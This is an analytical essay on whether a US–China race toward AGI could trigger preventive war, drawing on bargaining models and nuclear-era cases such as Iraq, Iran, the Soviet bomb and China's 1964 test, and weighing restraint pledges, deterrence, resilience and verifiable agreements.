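The worked example assumes that war does each side damage equal to only a tenth of the prize's value. Small changes in that figure have large effects. Suppose a war carries a 5 percent risk of a nuclear exchange, which each side would count as a loss of 10 units, the value of the whole prize. The expected damage to each side rises from 1 unit to 1.5. War is then worth 5.5 to the declining state and peace is worth up to 5.95, so a deal is possible even if the shift comes in one step. A nuclear war between the United States and China would do each of them far more damage than influence over a region is worth, so the example greatly overstates the temptation to fight one.

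Nuclear weapons also limit what the rising state can demand afterwards, if Fearon is right that AGI would give little leverage over a nuclear power. But the expected damage from a conventional war still varies. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models conventional wars that can escalate by accident. In the model, building up conventional forces changes how long a war lasts, and so how long an accident has to occur. Given this risk, a state may need larger conventional forces for deterrence. A leader might also greatly underestimate the damage by assuming that a strike on data centers would be quick and limited and would never escalate.

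Thresholds are a bigger problem for a policy of spreading the shift in power over time. The example assumes that power shifts in proportion to the rival's progress. If most of the military advantage arrives when AI can improve itself without human help, slowing the rival's earlier progress only delays the shift. Controls that slowed this final stage would lengthen it, but perhaps not by enough. At two-thirds speed, a stage that would have taken two months takes three, which leaves the two governments little time to negotiate a new settlement. If progress is gradual, the same controls could spread the shift over years.

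Finally, the model assumes that a war permanently settles who gets the prize. An attack on a rival's AI program would probably only postpone the question. If bombing its data centers and chip factories would delay it by one to five years, as the quantitative model described earlier suggests, the attacker would face the same decision again when the rival recovered, and the rival would have much more reason to want revenge.

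## What do states do when they expect a lead to run out?

In the bargaining model, the temptation to attack is strongest just before power shifts. Several governments have faced such a moment over nuclear weapons, but not all of them attacked. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after restricting its weapons programs for twelve years. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 after sanctions, sabotage and an agreement had slowed its nuclear work. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its first in 1964, although some Americans wanted to use force in both cases.

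### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors spent most of the 1990s finding and dismantling the programs, while sanctions cut off much of Iraq's oil income. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and didn't return until November 2002.

By then many officials in Washington expected containment to fail. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, and Iraq was earning billions of dollars from oil it sold outside UN control. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably couldn't make a bomb before 2007 if it had to produce the nuclear material itself, but might need only a year if it got the material abroad. The September 11 attacks had also made American leaders less willing to accept such risks. According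 to RAND's 2006 study of preventive attack, those leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before those adversaries attacked.

The invasion looked affordable because Iraq's army had never recovered from the 1991 Gulf War and the White House budget director suggested a cost of $50 to $60 billion. The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel later compared war with containment, using what people could have known in early 2003. They estimated that war would cost the United States $100 to $870 billion, and containment nearly $300 billion, or as much as $700 billion after allowing for several security risks. These ranges overlap too much to show whether Coe is right that the war happened because containment cost more. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

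Containment had worked much better than Washington believed. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had since lost much of its ability to restart it. They also thought Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once the sanctions ended, so the success might not have lasted. But Iraq was not close to having a bomb in 2003, and two weeks before the invasion the inspectors reported no sign that it had revived its nuclear program. Fear of a bomb can't fully explain the invasion, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

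### Iran, 2015 to 2026

The 2015 nuclear agreement measurably delayed Iran's program. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and limited its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. The time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, known as "breakout time", rose from two or three months to about a year. The main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years. Opponents argued that Iran would then be richer and free to expand its program. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, largely for that reason.

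Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In April 2021, days after an explosion damaged its enrichment plant at Natanz, it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usually used in weapons. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Leaving the agreement because it would eventually expire had therefore brought the feared short breakout time forward by years.

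Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and American bombers joined in on June 22. Israeli leaders said that Iran was close to a bomb, though American intelligence agencies had judged in March that it wasn't building one. The timing had at least as much to do with opportunity, because in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed many of Iran's air defenses. Iran's retaliation killed about 30 people in Israel, and it gave warning before firing at an American base in Qatar.

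Estimates of the delay varied as widely as they had after Stuxnet. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a much larger war that also targeted Iran's missiles and government. Iran fired on several Gulf states and disrupted oil shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so the second war harmed the attackers and their partners far more than the first.

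After the attacks of 2025, Iran had no known working enrichment plant, but its enriched uranium was unaccounted for. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when Israel first struck, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and they later believed that much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Nearly all the work of enriching that uranium to weapons grade is already done, so if Iran can recover it, a small hidden centrifuge plant could complete the enrichment.

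### The Soviet Union before 1949

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and a few people wanted it to use them, or threaten to, before the Soviet Union caught up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, so the last chance to attack it before it had nuclear weapons passed while the Americans believed they still had several years.

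Force didn't look promising anyway. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee studied the planned air attack on 70 Soviet cities and estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States might also have lost its European allies if it had gone to war to preserve the monopoly.

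Many Americans also thought a surprise attack would be wrong. In a speech in August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration promptly disowned the speech. By then the government was building many more bombs and had joined NATO, and it expected these to keep the Soviet Union in check.

Coe (2011) uses the end of the US nuclear monopoly as one example for a model built with Muhammet Bas. In the model, when one side already has a new military technology, war is more likely if its rival is likely to get it too, and if the resulting shift in power would be large and likely to last. The shift in 1949 was likely and lasting, but it wasn't very large at first, because the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and was far better able to deliver them.

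### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials considered bombing the nuclear sites and using commandos from Taiwan.

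In an April 1964 study, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected China to use its bomb mainly for prestige and to deter attacks, because American forces would remain vastly stronger. He thought an attack could at best gain some time, and that the United States might not know where all the important facilities were. His concern about the facilities was justified, because American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they didn't think was ready.

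In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open a strike on the nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason. China tested its bomb on October 16. An attack could have spread the war in Vietnam or drawn in the Soviet Union, which still had an alliance with China on paper, and Johnson faced an election three weeks after the test.

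### What separates the attacks from the restraint

| Target | Ability to retaliate | Confidence that force would work | Life with the rival's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Low | High, because the plan was to replace the government | Unacceptable to US leaders after 2001 |
| Iran, 2025 | Moderate, and recently much reduced | High enough for a delay | Unacceptable to Israel's leaders |
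| Soviet Union, before 1949 | High, against Western Europe | Low | Bad, but they expected to deter it |
| China, 1964 | Moderate, and perhaps high if the Soviet Union helped | Low | Bad, but probably bearable |

Within each row, the three considerations all favor the same decision, so these four cases can't show which matters most. Leaders may also adjust one judgment to fit another. For example, a government that can't attack without intolerable consequences has good reason to persuade itself that it can live with the rival's weapon.

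In 1994, the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. It thought a strike could destroy the reactor, and it regarded a North Korean bomb as very dangerous. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected a strike to start a terrible war, so the United States accepted an agreement instead. This suggests that a rival's power to retaliate can prevent an attack even when a state thinks the attack would succeed and sees the rival's weapon as very dangerous.

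Measures short of war can also make a later attack easier. Twelve years of sanctions and bombing left Iraq unable to defend itself, and Israel's operations in 2024 similarly weakened Iran's defenses. AI chip controls weaken China's defenses much less, because its roughly 600 nuclear warheads don't depend on the newest chips. This history suggests that a shrinking AI lead is less likely to end in an American attack than a shrinking nuclear lead over a weak state.

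### Would states go to war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash examine this question using four variables: how leaders expect power to shift, how well each kind of preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable regardless. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. They apply the variables to three scenarios in which the pressure to act might lead a state to use force, and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. They repeat this judgment in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

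*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes passages from that version. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to come quickly and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders are more likely to think they can catch up.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Their variables suggest why. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack before anyone has seen what AGI can do, and the leader it attacks may be stronger. A state that already has AGI knows what it would lose by sharing it. AGI might also strengthen its attacks and defenses, at least for a time.

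The nuclear cases fit this to some extent. The United States and Israel already had nuclear weapons when they attacked Iraq and Iran, and they wanted to keep other states from getting them. But the closest match to a monopoly on AGI is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which ended without an attack. A monopoly may make an attack more tempting without making it likely.

Clark warns that when government advisers persuade a leader that AGI will be extraordinarily powerful, they may also make that leader more willing to attack. He doesn't conclude that advisers should withhold that view from leaders. Similarly, an official who defends chip controls by saying that whoever gets AGI first will dominate forever is also giving a reason for war if the controls fail.

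Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would fight. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research. They think states could become more willing to fight if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

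A war might also begin over something else, such as Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there harder to settle. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood, even if AGI makes one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Delaying China's AI program wouldn't remove that danger, and might add to it if China blamed the United States.

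Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race could therefore be more stable. If she is right, slowing a rival may add to the danger by prolonging this period. But Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks a fast race is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. His view seems more convincing for now, since incidents at American companies have already interrupted their work, while no government is known to have come close to attacking another over AGI.

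### Should the United States plan to intervene?

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report divides the future competition into four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to achieve it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. The phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is gradual or hard to observe.

A government's reasons to attack change from phase to phase. In the first, it can't be sure that its rival will ever build AGI. In the second, it has its last chance to prevent a monopoly, though it might recognize this only afterwards, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb. In the third, only one state has AGI, and it may want to attack to keep the other from getting it. In the fourth, both have AGI, so an attack can no longer preserve or prevent a monopoly, although the two states might still fight over who uses AGI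 better.

Stokes wants the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event, he said agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. He raised possibilities including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers.

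The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes MAIM, the standoff based on threats of sabotage, but its argument counts against any plan to strike. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the rival's progress would not be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

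In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) object to racing at all. The case for a race assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and they argue that these same assumptions imply a race is extremely dangerous. If losing would threaten the United States, China presumably has the same reason to stop an American program. American preparations to intervene against China's program would then give China a model for doing the same.

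But an exercise commits a government to very little, and it could show that an attack is a bad idea, as Robert Johnson's study of China in 1964 did. A secret exercise seems worth holding if it seriously examines Chinese retaliation and what would happen when China rebuilt. Public talk of striking data centers is harder to defend because it gives China a reason to hide and disperse its program. The United States would then have worse intelligence if it ever had to decide whether to attack.

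### How the slowed state might see it

A state that has fallen behind because of a rival's controls might fear that it will never catch up. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. Japan had imported most of its oil from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply that summer, the Japanese navy had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight. Japan grew weaker each month it waited, and it attacked in December.

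The comparison has limits. Japan was already fighting a large war in China, and it could seize oil in the Dutch East Indies. Capturing Taiwan wouldn't give Beijing a comparable supply of chips, because the island's factories depend on foreign equipment, materials and expertise. China can also make some chips itself, and it has a nuclear deterrent, so falling behind in AI threatens its survival much less than running out of oil threatened Japan's war effort.

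China might not see the danger the same way. Delaney expects it to follow American AI development closely, and doubts that American companies could keep their technical progress secret. But he notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If China doesn't think a decisive American lead is coming, it has little reason to attack to prevent one. The worst outcome might be for China to lose that skepticism suddenly, when the American lead was already large.

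### Could the leader promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States try to protect itself from preventive attack by convincing its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The paper compares this approach to Cold War decisions to design American nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

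They identify two difficulties with promises of restraint. First, AI might make the United States so powerful that today's penalties for breaking a promise would seem trivial. If it pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, the damage to its reputation from breaking that pledge might be small compared with what it could gain. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be out of office when the promise matters, and even the same president might want different things once dominance was possible.

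Patell and Guest don't think these measures would be enough if an adversary were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it to destroy other states. But real adversaries are much less sure, so partial reassurance could be enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that it would then trample China. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent. If China would attack at anything above 10 percent, the United States only has to reduce the last figure from 40 to 33 percent. If China were certain of the first two, the United States would have to reduce it to 10 percent.

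A promise of restraint is also easier to believe if the rival expects to catch up soon, because the promise doesn't have to hold for as long. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that an American government that would break the promise comes to power, the chance is 14 percent over three years and 40 percent over ten. A policy that keeps China far behind for longer therefore makes an American promise of restraint less believable. Washington could try to make up for this with stronger commitments, but the longer the lead lasted, the stronger they would have to be.

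Their proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and changing the rules for how the government uses them. Some of the more speculative ideas would make violating a rival's sovereignty difficult or impossible instead of merely discouraging it. A rival would have more reason to trust those, but they depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet. For now, the United States probably can't offer much more than moderate reassurance, which is most useful while China still doubts that it is in danger.

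### What could replace force when the lead closes?

The leader could renew the controls. The United States has done this several times by closing gaps in its chip rules, and UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a provision of the 2015 agreement. But by then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for more than four years. Controls can slow a rival's further progress but can't undo the progress it has already made, so they help least when the lead is nearly gone.

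A state can deter its rivals without staying ahead of them. The United States learned to live with Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons by making an attack with them suicidal, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would also deter many uses of AGI. Mueller thinks the main difficulty is making such threats credible, because retaliating can hurt the state that does it. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous may be very hard to deter, so deterrence should work better against missile strikes than against cyberattacks and quiet sabotage. Mueller also considers threats of retaliation in kind weak against a state that is losing the race, since it may be glad to sacrifice its own AI program if the leader loses a better one.

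*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In the passages Clark quotes, the later RAND paper also recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers if AGI depends on very large computing sites.

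Resilience would reduce the temptation to attack, because an enemy would gain less by striking American data centers and American leaders would have less to fear from China getting AGI. In the four nuclear cases, states held back when they were confident they could live with the rival's weapon, and a resilience strategy tries to create the same confidence about AGI. Resilience is also useful even if the forecasts about AGI are wrong.

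Protecting an AI industry would be expensive, and an enemy could still attack whatever remains unprotected. If China adopted the same measures, covert sabotage would also become less effective at slowing its program. Mueller points out that a country can't make its AI industry as safe as possible and also leave it vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, as MAIM would require. Protection still looks like the safer choice, because most protective measures threaten nobody.

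The last alternative is an agreement that sets limits both sides can check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because military and civilian systems are often almost identical and inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Such standards would be easier to check than a limit on all advanced AI, but they wouldn't prevent a civilian project from producing AGI.

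The Iranian case shows that when an agreement's limits expire on a fixed date, opponents can present that date as the moment danger returns and argue for leaving early. An AI agreement could instead end its limits when both sides meet agreed safety and inspection standards, with regular talks about extending the limits. The end date would be less certain, which China might dislike, but neither government would have a date by which it had to attack.
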